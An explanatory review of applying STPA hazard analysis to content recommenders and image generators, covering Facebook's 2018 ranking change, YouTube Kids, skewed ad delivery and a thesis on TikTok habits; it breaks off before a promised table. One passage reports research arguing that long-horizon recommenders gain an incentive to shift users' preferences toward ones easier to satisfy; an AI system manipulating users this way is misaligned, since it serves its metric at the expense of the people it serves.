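# Hazard analysis of recommender and text-to-image systems with STPA

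## How STPA works, and how a social harm can count as a loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which works out how a system could cause a loss, ideally before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomas developed it for complex and dangerous technology. It is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

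Since 2022 a small group of researchers has tried STPA, or the theory behind it, on two kinds of consumer software. Recommenders select and rank the content a user sees on a service such as YouTube or TikTok, and text-to-image models generate pictures from written prompts. The losses in these studies are mostly social, such as exclusion, stereotyping and loss of autonomy. The literature is small, and much of it is proofs of concept and student projects.

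### Safety as a matter of control

STPA rests on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Older methods assume that an accident is a chain of failures, in which a broken part or a human error causes the next failure. Engineers using these methods try to make each part more reliable or put barriers between failures. Leveson objects that a modern system can cause a loss while every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the coast of Washington State, where a car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Ferries moved the parked cars with their engines off, which triggered the device even though neither the ferries nor the cars had a fault. The rental cars would not start on arrival,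 and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

Under STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system, and people and machines maintain it through control and feedback. A controller (a person, an organisation or a program) issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. The controller bases its decisions on a process model, which is its understanding of the process and may be wrong. Before a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014, the operators added heat because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly. Everyone involved believed that the liquid inside could not react with the catalyst, but it did. Leveson points out that the protective devices all worked as designed. She therefore measures risk by how well the controls can keep the system within its limits, whereas older methods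 use the probability and severity of failures.

### The four steps, on a roof

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, introduces the first step of the method with the example of a construction company repairing a roof. The foreman and the later steps below were invented to continue that example.

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis, starting with losses. A loss is an outcome that violates something a stakeholder values, in this case the death or injury of a worker (L-1). A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. Here the hazard is "workers are on the roof with nothing to stop a fall from its edge" (H-1, which leads to L-1). The analyst also draws a boundary around whatever the company can control, which includes fences on this roof but not fences on the neighbour's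 roof or the wind. Leveson and Thomas advise that a hazard should describe the whole system and not name a broken component, since naming one cause this early makes the others easy to overlook. It should also not contain the word "unsafe", because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. More than about seven to ten hazards is usually a sign of needless detail. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that workers on the roof must always have something to stop a fall.

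In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with authority running from top to bottom. The company's manager, who sets the deadline and pays for equipment, is at the top. The foreman comes next, then the crew. Control actions point downwards, as when the foreman clears the crew to start work or orders them down. Feedback points upwards, as when the crew report a loose rail or the foreman inspects the edge himself. The foreman's process model contains the belief that the rails are up. His control algorithm is the rule he uses to decide, which might be "clear the crew once I have checked the rails". An arrow from the foreman to the crew does not mean that the crew will obey. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller who must make a decision without any feedback to base it on.

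The third step is a search for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not provide it. The foreman does not order the crew down when a rail has come loose.
- The controller provides it in the wrong circumstances. The foreman clears the crew to work while one edge has no rail.
- The timing or the order is wrong. He orders the crew down ten minutes after the rail has given way.
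- It stops too soon or lasts too long. At a corner where no rail will fit, he holds a worker's safety line and lets go before the worker is back behind the rail.

The last way applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". They put actions of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too gently or on one side only, in subcategories.

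A complete UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In "the foreman gives clearance to work while one edge has no rail [H-1]", the foreman is the source, "gives" is the type, clearance is the control action, the missing rail is the context, and "[H-1]" is the link to a hazard. The context has to be the actual state of the roof. Beginners often write "The foreman gives clearance because he wrongly thinks the rail is up", which mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause of it. STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst lists a UCA even where there is a safeguard, such as the workers' harnesses, because the safeguard may fail.

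In the fourth step, the analyst identifies causes by writing loss scenarios. Some explain why a UCA would occur. For example, the foreman might check the rails at seven, but a delivery team removes a section at eight to lift tiles on to the roof. Nobody tells him, so his process model is now wrong because he lacks feedback. Or the foreman might skip the check because the manager's deadline is so tight. Other scenarios explain how a correct control action could fail to take effect, as when the foreman orders the crew down but they can't hear him over a saw. From each scenario the analyst can derive a requirement, such as that nobody may remove a rail without telling the foreman first, and trace it back through the UCA and the hazard to the loss it should prevent. The steps are iterative, so a UCA that fits no hazard on the list usually means that a hazard is missing.

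### From a value to a loss

A loss in STPA does not have to be an injury. Leveson and Thomas's list of possible losses includes death, pollution, damage to reputation, leaks of sensitive information, and anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. In their method, the analyst identifies the stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and turns each value into the loss of that value. If the neighbours of the house care about the historic look of their street, the analyst can list "loss of the street's historic appearance" beside L-1. The second and third steps then proceed as before. Similarly, if a person values deciding for herself how long she spends on an app, the analyst of a recommender can list "loss of autonomy".

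An analyst who lists harms from scratch will probably miss some, so a catalogue is useful. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Renee Shelby, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) present a taxonomy based on a review of some 170 articles. They define sociotechnical harms as "adverse lived experiences of individuals and communities" and sort them into five classes.

| Class of harm | What happens | An example from a feed or an image generator |
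|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group | An image generator produces demeaning stereotypes |
| Allocative | A group loses access to opportunities or resources | A feed shows advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | An image generator makes good pictures only for prompts about Western culture |
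| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's well-being or agency | Someone generates sexual images of a person without that person's consent |
| Social system | Harm accumulates across a society and its institutions | A feed spreads misinformation widely |

The examples of stereotypes, Western prompts and sexual images correspond to risks of image generators discussed in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The job advertisements are hypothetical.

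An STPA needs something more specific than a class of harm. For the quality-of-service row, a company about to release an image generator might define the loss as "users from minority cultures lose equal use of the product". A matching hazard is "the generator makes clearly worse wedding pictures for some cultures than for others". One UCA would be "the product team approves the release while its tests cover the weddings of one culture only". In a possible loss scenario, the team sees only an average score for image quality, which hides the poor results for small groups. This analysis is more specific than a finding that the model is biased, because it identifies a particular decision, the team responsible and the feedback that team lacked.

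Adding a social harm to the list of losses is easier than deciding whose values the list should reflect. Everyone agrees that a crashed aircraft is a loss, but Rismani and colleagues describe the harms of AI systems as diverse and contested, with no single agreed notion of what is acceptable. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses, and the people who appear in a stereotyped picture may be none of these. Defenders of the method can reply that the list of losses is written down first, so an outsider can see what is missing and object. That seems right, but it helps only if an outsider gets to see the list. Rismani and colleagues make the milder claim that the procedure cannot force an analyst to be exhaustive but does make an omission visible.

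Social hazards are also hard to word precisely. "The system shows harmful content" leaves "harmful" undefined, just as "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight" leaves "unsafe" undefined, and Leveson and Thomas tell beginners to avoid hazards of this kind. Air traffic controllers have a numerical minimum for the separation between aircraft. There is no comparable figure for how stereotyped a set of pictures may be, so an analyst who wants a usable hazard has to choose a standard and defend it.

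### FMEA, the older alternative

Several of the studies compare STPA with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s. The analyst lists the steps of a process or the functions of a system and asks how each could fail. For each failure mode, the analyst records an effect, a cause and a means of detection, then scores three things from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how likely the failure is to go unnoticed. The product of the three scores is the Risk Priority Number, and the failures with the highest numbers get attention first. Suppose a bracket on the roof rail could work loose and cause a potentially fatal fall, with scores of 9, 3 and 4. Its Risk Priority Number is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, out of a possible 1,000. A nuisance with scores of 2, 8 and 7 comes to 112 and would rank above the fall, so the product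 should be interpreted with some care.

Leveson and Thomas have a deeper objection to FMEA. Examining parts one at a time works if the parts behave the same way in isolation as in the whole and no feedback loops connect them, and they think software-heavy systems no longer meet those conditions. They also wrote in 2018 that in every comparison so far, STPA had found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. This is a strong claim, and it comes from the method's own developers. Leveson was more reserved in 2026, at least about comparisons with HAZOP, an older method common in the chemical industry. She wrote that very few of those comparisons had been scientific and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. The one she rates highest concerned a fertiliser plant, where an expert HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a requirement for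 shutting off a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This supports looking beyond component failures in a chemical plant, but it provides no evidence about stereotypes or misinformation.

### Who brought these methods to machine learning

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued for a system-safety approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Others had already suggested FMEA for internal audits of machine-learning products. Edgar Jatho and colleagues published a first STPA of a machine-learning system in 2022. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues followed it in 2023 with *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, which covers two systems.

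They objected that developers and auditors assessed machine learning by picking metrics ad hoc, such as an accuracy score or a so-called fairness metric, and applying them to a single model. But a model reaches people as part of a product, alongside other software and run by an organisation, and many social harms come from how these interact. Rismani and colleagues gave much the same reasons in *Beyond the ML Model*, and added that the people responsible for managing social risks often know little about the models. They can still benefit from a method that concentrates on teams, processes and interactions.

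One of the two systems that Jatho and colleagues analysed was a risk score that doctors and pharmacists in a majority of American states must consult when they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. States adopted such scores largely to prevent deaths from opioid overdose. The analysts noticed that the score was instead built to minimise the diversion of prescription drugs to illegal or unintended use, and concluded that reducing diversion might even raise the number of deaths. Testing how accurately the model predicted diversion would not have revealed this problem. The conclusion is less well supported than the observation about what the score minimises. Nationally, diversion fell and overdose deaths rose over the period in which states adopted the programmes, but many other factors could explain that. The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert also had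 no access to the scoring system or its data, and reconstructed it from manuals, legal documents and earlier research.

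## The recommender as a controller of its user: three failures at Facebook and YouTube

A recommender fits Leveson's definition of a controller because it acts on a user and receives feedback about what the user does. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022), a short paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies Leveson's control theory to the feedback loop between a recommendation algorithm and a single user. It gives four conditions that any controller must meet, and traces three well-known failures at Facebook and YouTube to conditions that the recommender did not meet. Liu and Dean call this part of their analysis preliminary. The paper is not a full STPA, since it has no list of losses, no control structure for the company and no table of unsafe control actions.

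### The loop and its four conditions

In this loop, the algorithm is the controller, its recommendations are the control actions, and the user is the controlled process. The feedback is whatever the user does in response, such as clicking on an article, watching a video to the end or flagging it. Liu and Dean acknowledge other loops, in which creators adapt their content to whatever succeeds and moderators decide what to remove, but they set these aside.

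They take the four conditions from Leveson and from W. Ross Ashby's work on cybernetics in the 1950s:

- Goal: the controller has an objective, together with safety constraints on how it may pursue that objective.
- Action: the controller can do something that affects the process.
- Model: the controller has a process model, which it uses to estimate the present state of the process and the effect of each action.
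- Observability: the controller receives feedback from which it can work out the state of the process.

The safety constraints add to the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Designers in that field often specify only the reward.

Some notation helps to separate the last two conditions. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user with two equations, which look like this with slightly simpler symbols:

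x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

Here x(t) is the user's internal state at time t, r(t) is what the recommender shows her, and y(t) is what she does. The function f describes how recommendations change her state, and g describes how her behaviour depends on that state. The model condition requires the recommender to have a good approximation of f, and the observability condition requires y to carry enough information to recover x.

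### An autopilot and an article recommender

Liu and Dean illustrate the conditions with two controllers. One is a car's autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes. The other is a recommender they call Up-Next, which chooses the next thing for a user to read.

The autopilot's goal is to reach a destination efficiently without breaking any traffic laws. Up-Next's goal of getting the user to click is equally clear, but its safety constraints are much less so. One might be that the recommendations should not make the user more depressed, but there is no agreed definition of an accident for this kind of product. Existing American law did not supply one either. According to the paper, it constrained moderation to some extent but not the selection of content.

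The two also differ in their actions. Turning the steering wheel has a clear effect on the car's path, but the effect of one article on a reader is harder to define, especially if she gets information from many other places.

Engineers can base the autopilot's process model on the laws of physics and refine it with driving data. They also build cars so that simple approximations hold. People are not designed to be easy to model, and it is unclear what a model of a reader should contain. It might need only what she wants to read now, or it might also need her mood and long-term aims. If Up-Next only has to predict clicks, its designers don't need to settle this question. A black-box model will make some mistakes, for instance when the user takes up a new hobby, but it can still be good enough to increase clicks.

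A user's state is less observable than a car's. A car's engineers choose how many sensors it has and where to put them, whereas Up-Next mostly receives data on clicks and reading time. Suppose two people each read six articles about an illness in one evening, one out of curiosity and the other with mounting anxiety. Their states x differ but their behaviour y is the same, so no model can tell them apart from clicks alone. Psychologists have questionnaires for such states, but Liu and Dean consider them too imprecise for an engineering analysis.

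Up-Next can observe its objective but not its safety constraints, which is the most useful point in this comparison. A company can therefore improve the recommender for years, by every measure it has, without learning whether the product harms anyone. The contrast with the car is slightly overstated, however. An autopilot has to deal with other drivers, whose intentions it cannot observe, and the paper's summary lists both physical and psychological systems as only "partially observable", so the difference seems to be one of degree.

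### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts in its news feed by a metric called Meaningful Social Interactions. The company said this would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. According to the blog post *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the score included likes but gave more weight to shares, comments and reactions other than likes. Liu and Dean describe the metric more narrowly, as giving priority to posts with long comments.

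The paper traces the resulting anger on the platform to the model condition, because Facebook failed to anticipate what would happen when it promoted posts of this kind. It suggests that long comments may not have been strongly associated with negative content while Facebook was developing the metric, and that the association grew once people responded to the metric. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on it.

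The underlying evidence is journalism based on internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. He complained that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that white people say, which received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble finding an audience.

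Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage, according to passages of the article quoted in Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021). They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", but this describes which posts people reshare and does not compare the feed before and after the change. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in which divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. It added that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm. The staff who saw the internal data blamed the change, which is some evidence that it had an effect, but none of the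 published evidence isolates that effect.

The diagnosis has two further problems. First, the best-documented mechanism lies outside the loop that the paper analyses. Publishers changed what they produced, but the loop contains only one algorithm and one user. Liu and Dean notice this, and remark that the change may have led to the creation of more toxic content as well as its spread. The later model by De Pasquale and colleagues gives creators their own state and equations, so it can represent a publisher who shifts towards sensational material because it gets engagement.

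Second, the company probably knew at least something about the problem. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quotes a slide from a 2018 internal presentation, which warned that Facebook would feed users "more and more divisive content" if nobody checked the algorithms. The presentation may have come after the launch of the metric, so it does not prove that anyone foresaw the consequences, but it does show that some employees had a fairly accurate process model within the year. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that the company then largely shelved its research on polarisation, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, resisted proposed fixes to the 2018 change.

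A wrong process model could explain why Facebook introduced the metric, but not why executives resisted changing it after their own staff had told them about the problem. That looks more like a failure of the goal condition, and the control loop also leaves out the people who set the goal. A full STPA would place the executives above the algorithm in the control structure and treat the researchers' memos as feedback to them. One UCA might then be "executives do not change the ranking metric when internal research links it to angrier posts". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where people in the organisation knew about the risk beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisation from acting.

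### Disturbing videos on YouTube Kids

The second failure concerns violent and sexual videos on YouTube Kids, which the writer James Bridle described in a 2017 essay. YouTube at first relied on passive moderation, with moderators reviewing videos after someone flagged them. Liu and Dean trace the failure to the observability condition. A young child may not realise that a video is disturbing, or may not be able to react to it. The video may therefore lose little watch time, leaving the recommender with no sign of a problem. The moderators also do not learn of the video until a supervising adult notices and flags it.

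This explanation fits the case better than the previous one, although the paper gives no figures for watch time or flags, so the mechanism is inferred from what young children are like. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) support part of it in *Automated Trouble*, which collects media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 about harms involving social media algorithms. They note that very young viewers on YouTube cannot type search terms and so depend entirely on recommendations. But they classify the case as manipulation rather than missing feedback, because channels made increasingly bizarre children's videos to suit the algorithm and earn money. The two explanations are compatible, since producers could exploit the algorithm partly because their audience was unable to object.

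YouTube later began to rely on creators it had approved in advance, according to a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* article that Liu and Dean cite. Children still provide poor feedback, which the paper identifies as the cause, but the company restricted the recommender's available actions so that there are fewer harmful videos it can recommend. This is a sensible response to a process that nobody can observe well. It probably works best for a product with a narrow audience, because a general feed that carried only pre-approved creators would be a very different service.

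### Job and housing adverts

The third failure has much stronger evidence. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts and measured who saw them. Users saw the adverts millions of times. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see the advert. The researchers tested whether this second stage, called ad delivery, could skew the audience by itself.

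In the main employment test, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. They ran all the adverts at the same time for 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the housing test, the share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% for some adverts to over 72% for others. Because the job adverts faced identical competition from other advertisers, competition alone could not explain the differences in their audiences.

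The team ran another experiment to find out where the skew came from. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that a person saw only a white square but the image data remained in the file. When they targeted all American users, the audience was about 58% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 44% men for the "female" ones. Users could not see the difference between the pictures, so their reactions could not have caused the skew. The researchers concluded that Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and predicting who would find them relevant.

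Liu and Dean trace this failure to the goal condition. American law prohibits discrimination by race and sex in housing and employment, but the system's goal was to find the people most likely to click, with no constraint against discrimination. The invisible pictures show that a process model was also involved, since the skew came from a prediction about users before they had responded. The diagnosis still seems right, because a better prediction would not have removed the conflict. If men really are more likely to click on adverts for lumberjacks, a system that maximises clicks will still show those adverts mostly to men, even with a perfectly accurate model. De Pasquale and colleagues make the same point about recommenders in general, that even perfect predictions of what users want do not produce a fair distribution of attention.

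The experiment does not fully support the conclusion that the workshop paper draws from it. Ali and colleagues studied only their own adverts and do not claim that all adverts for lumber jobs reach mostly white men. They call the skew in job and housing adverts "potentially discriminatory" and leave the legal question to lawyers. They also found a second cause of the skew, which Liu and Dean explicitly set aside. When they ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, apparently because women were more expensive to reach. Changing the recommender's objective would not necessarily fix this effect.

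By the time of the study, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued Facebook for "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that its delivery system contributed to discrimination. To settle another lawsuit, the company agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender and certain kinds of location. These rules constrain targeting, which is a control action by advertisers, rather than delivery, which is a control action by Facebook's system. Ali and colleagues had used no discriminatory targeting, and their adverts still reached skewed audiences.

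Fixing delivery itself would require a constraint on the platform. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to treat fairness as a soft constraint, a term in the objective that the system balances against engagement over a long period. They argue that this can even improve the platform's performance, since a healthy mix of users and creators keeps both from leaving. A soft constraint may suit the distribution of attention among musicians, but it is harder to accept for job adverts, where the law does not allow a company to offset discrimination with engagement. STPA treats a safety constraint as something the system must enforce, which seems a better model for job adverts.

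### Can a person be a controlled process?

Describing a person as a process to be controlled, like a chemical reactor, is open to two objections. People have reasons for what they read, and they can resist a recommendation or close the app. The description might also encourage engineers to think that steering people is acceptable. Liu and Dean concede that the language is "not a perfect fit" for beings with agency and free will. They say that they use it to draw on safety engineering, and that they do not endorse the possibility or desirability of "mind control".

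Liu and Dean recommend that researchers learn to estimate users' hidden psychological states, so that a recommender could respect constraints such as not deepening a depression. The same estimates could also help a recommender exploit those states. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a system trained to do well over a long horizon has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A better model of the user therefore makes the product safer only if the system's goal already includes the right constraints. Liu and Dean ask ethicists, designers, users and lawmakers to discuss those constraints, but they do not say that this discussion has to happen before researchers learn to estimate users' states.

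They also mention that the roles can be reversed, with the user as the controller and the algorithm as the controlled process. They say only that this brings out problems of user experience and recourse, and do not develop the idea. Suppose a woman wants to stop seeing videos about dieting. Her control actions include scrolling past them, pressing a "not interested" button and searching for something else. Her feedback is the next set of recommendations, and her process model is her guess about how the feed reacts. If she believes that watching a video in order to criticise it counts against it, but the algorithm counts only the minutes watched, her control action has the opposite effect to the one she intended.

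In two of the three failures, users had little means of controlling the recommender. The small children on YouTube had almost no control actions because they could not search. A woman who never sees an advert for a lumber job gets no feedback showing that she is missing it, and Ali and colleagues note that users cannot correct the negative inferences that Facebook makes about them. In both cases the company would have to provide the remedy, because it decides what controls and information users get.

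The choice between the two descriptions affects who seems responsible. Liu and Dean make the algorithm the controller to draw attention to how companies design it. An analysis with the user in control can show that a "not interested" button does nothing, but it can also suggest that unhappy users should simply press it more often. Kroll and colleagues criticise current AI safety work for shifting responsibility for risk to operators and consumers in this way. A full control structure could contain both loops, with the company above them. For a company's own safety analysis, the algorithm is the better starting point because the company can change it.

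### Later work on feeds

Dean and various co-authors have since continued to work on the mathematics of the loop rather than on hazard analysis. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), Dean, Dong and colleagues call for formal models of how a system and its users change each other. The model in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes that a platform's filters work perfectly, so harmful content exists only elsewhere. Even then, the recommender can contribute to harm if its recommendations change what users like in ways that make them more likely to seek out such content. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that better moderation would be enough to prevent this harm.

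There appears to have been no peer-reviewed STPA or STAMP-based accident analysis of a content feed since the 2022 paper. Kroll and colleagues write about AI systems in general. Jatho and colleagues analysed two systems, neither of which was a feed; the second was facial recognition in criminal justice. The closest later work comes from Delft University of Technology, where one project applied STPA to the habits of TikTok users in Vietnam.

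## Habit formation on TikTok: an STPA with students in Vietnam

The Delft project is Nhi Tran's master's thesis, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, supervised by Roel Dobbe and Lavinia Marin and defended in July 2025. Tran (2025) applies all four steps of STPA to a working content feed and ends with recommendations to the Vietnamese government. Tran searched for earlier applications of STAMP or STPA to social and sociotechnical systems and found nine, including an electronic voting system and a digital identity programme, but none involving social media.

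The evidence is thin. One student did the whole analysis. The interviews were with twelve female students at Hue University in April 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. Tran had no time to interview anyone at TikTok or in the government, and instead pieced together the control structure from job adverts, company documents, laws and academic articles. Twelve interviews can show how a habit works in some people's lives but not how common it is, and Tran warns that the findings may not generalise.

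### How a habit forms without reflection

Marin uses "unreflective habit formation" to mean acquiring a habit without being aware of it or choosing to accept it. Tran explains the process with a behaviour model by Pinder and colleagues. A familiar situation, such as lying in bed before sleep, cues possible responses, some of them quick impulses and others slower intentions. The impulse usually comes first and takes less effort, so a tired or stressed person tends to act on it. Each time the person repeats a response in the same situation, that response becomes more likely, until it is the default.

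Rewards, particularly unpredictable ones, speed up habit formation. Tran argues that social media companies design for this effect and follow the Hook Model, a cycle from a book on habit-forming products. A trigger prompts an action, the action brings a reward, and the user comes back because the reward varies. Someone who opens TikTok in a spare moment may find a very funny video immediately, or only after twenty dull ones.

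Tran assesses what this does to a user's autonomy along five dimensions, which combine philosophical accounts of autonomy with research on how people interact with computers:

- Decision: how far the user reflects before she responds to a stimulus.
- Execution: how far she carries out the response intentionally.
- Self-congruence: how far her decisions and actions fit her own values and goals.
- Interdependence: whether her social relationships support her autonomy or weaken it.
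- System hostility: how far the platform's design impedes her autonomy.

Tran concludes from the literature that this kind of habit formation violates autonomy in three of these dimensions. It violates decision because the response is automatic, and execution because no real intention precedes the response. The platform also counts as a hostile system because its unpredictable rewards discourage reflection. Whether a habit fits the user's values varies, and the model of habit formation does not cover the influence of her friends.

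Nearly all the students interviewed kept up "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other messages on TikTok. Some valued a long streak as proof of a friendship, while others kept theirs going to avoid complaints. One student said that her friends grumbled at her in class when she broke a streak, and sometimes phoned to remind her. Another sometimes sent random videos just to keep a streak going. Tran concludes that streaks lead friends to enforce each other's daily use, so interdependence can suffer too.

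Most of the students opened TikTok whenever they were bored, and many used it before falling asleep. One compared being without it to an addiction and added that everyone around her was the same. This fits the account of an automatic habit fairly well.

Other parts of the interviews fit less well. Before buying something on TikTok's shop, students typically read other users' comments, compared sellers and checked their budget for the month. Some used the app to learn about marketing or practical language for jobs in tourism. Tran accepts that the shoppers decided deliberately, but argues that the feed had already created the desire to buy by showing them so many women they wanted to resemble. The students might equally have picked up that desire from friends or magazines. Interviews cannot settle this, because Tran considers both careful and impulsive shoppers to be influenced by the feed.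 An experiment that changed what people saw and measured what they then wanted would be a better test.

### The three losses

Tran names three losses, for which the evidence is uneven: time, the ability to focus, and what the thesis calls "identity rigidification", in which a narrow feed fixes a person in one identity.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of time. Most of the students used TikTok mainly at home, where nothing made them stop, as the next class would during a break. Most either did not know about TikTok's tools for managing screen time or ignored them. One student had set a limit of an hour, but when the alarm went off she typed in her password and carried on. She said that at such times she could not stop. Tran did not measure anyone's screen time, but this student at least spent longer on TikTok than she had planned.

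The interviews' only evidence for the loss of focus is that TikTok interrupts people. One student had turned off its notifications. The others received notifications about orders, messages and reactions to their posts, and sometimes opened the app in response. Tran did not test anyone's concentration. The claim that interruptions and short videos weaken the ability to concentrate comes from the literature, some of which is older than TikTok.

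The third loss concerns role models. The students mostly saw women they described as cute or elegant, and they skipped videos of women in revealing clothes, which several found repellent. Many copied the cute gestures and used filters to look cuter. Some also admired celebrities for their independence or generosity, but none reported imitating those qualities. Tran worries that the feed encourages students to care more about appearance than about intelligence or a career. However, the students helped narrow their feeds by skipping videos. Tran also interviewed each student only once, so the interviews cannot show that their identities had become more rigid.

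Leveson and Thomas derive losses from what stakeholders value, but these three losses did not come from Tran's interviewees. Most were neutral or positive about TikTok, and many would probably not agree that they had lost anything by looking cute. Tran could reply, correctly, that people cannot report a loss that develops outside their awareness, but this gives the analyst a lot of freedom to decide what other people have lost. The loss of time is easier to defend because it can be based on a limit that the user set for herself.

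### A harm without an accident

None of Tran's losses happens at a definite moment, unlike a worker's fall from a roof, so the analyst cannot ask what state the system was in just before. One or two sessions on TikTok may do no harm, but the losses begin after some number of sessions, *n*, and become too severe to undo easily after some larger number, *y*. Nobody knows either number, and the user may not notice when she passes them. Without some threshold, the analyst cannot say which state of the system is hazardous.

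Some slow harms are easier to analyze. Factory noise damages hearing gradually, and one loud shift may leave no measurable trace, but safety authorities have set exposure limits. An analyst can therefore write "noise on the factory floor exceeds the daily limit" and continue as usual. There is no agreed limit for losing one's focus or narrowing one's identity, and Tran leaves finding one to experts in those fields.

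Tran's solution was to analyse the habit instead of the losses. Tran counted each time a user opens TikTok on impulse as a small accident. These accidents are easier to observe than a gradual decline in attention, and preventing them should prevent the habit and so limit the losses. The hazard is then that users feel bored, tired or stressed, or have free time, and respond by using TikTok without thinking.

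For this hazard, Tran wrote the constraint that the system must not encourage users to open the app without thinking. Tran reasoned that TikTok bears at least an equal share of the responsibility. Mechanically inverting the hazard would instead have required users to stop opening the app without thinking. Tran's version seems better, since a constraint is useful only if someone in the control structure can enforce it.

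The new target makes the analysis workable, but the analysis still needs a threshold. Two of Tran's unsafe control actions (UCAs) apply when a session "has already been too long", and the thesis does not define "too long". The hazard also covers a student who opens TikTok without thinking and spends three harmless minutes on it while waiting for a bus.

### Who controls the habit

One of Tran's two diagrams, the hierarchical control structure, shows the institutions, with the National Assembly and the government at the top. They act through a 2018 cybersecurity law, a 2024 decree on internet services and a code of conduct for social media. At the time of these measures, the Ministry of Information and Communications was responsible for supervising TikTok and could investigate the company and demand corrections. TikTok's Trust and Safety team is below the government in the diagram and includes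 developers, moderators, lawyers and risk managers.

Both levels mostly control content. The decree requires platforms to report traffic statistics and help remove illegal material, while the Trust and Safety job adverts mostly concern moderation and fraud. Under the code of conduct, platforms should also prevent the exploitation and psychological abuse of users, but none of the three documents explicitly covers unreflective habits. Vietnam limits usage time for minors, which is partly why Tran chose to study adults. For adults, neither of the structure's two layers of safety control targets these habits, a gap that a list of harmful features would not have revealed.

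The functional control diagram shows how the product itself works. TikTok's product development team controls two automated controllers, the recommenders and the application. The recommenders choose the videos, and the application runs everything else on the screen. Both act on the user through the interface. The user is also a controller, because she taps, searches and skips, but she can do only what the team has made possible. The controlled processes are her habit and attention.

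These two processes reinforce each other. Habit leads her to open the app, and the videos then hold her attention for longer than she planned. The longer she stays, the more data the recommenders have for choosing the next videos. Better-chosen videos are more rewarding, which strengthens the habit. The team's process model is the Hook Model, and the feedback the team receives is mostly engagement metrics, such as the number of active users and session length.

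This diagram is more complete than Liu and Dean's loop of one algorithm and one user, because it includes the people who design the algorithm and the user's attempts at control. It also shows a problem with observability, one of their four conditions for control, because the team cannot tell from a long session whether the user enjoyed it or wanted to stop an hour earlier. The diagram's main weakness is its reliance on job adverts, which can indicate which teams exist but are poor evidence of how those teams make decisions.

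### From unsafe control actions to policy

Tran lists 17 UCAs and turns each into a constraint on a controller. The table gives four of them in shortened form, each with the recommendation that fits it best.

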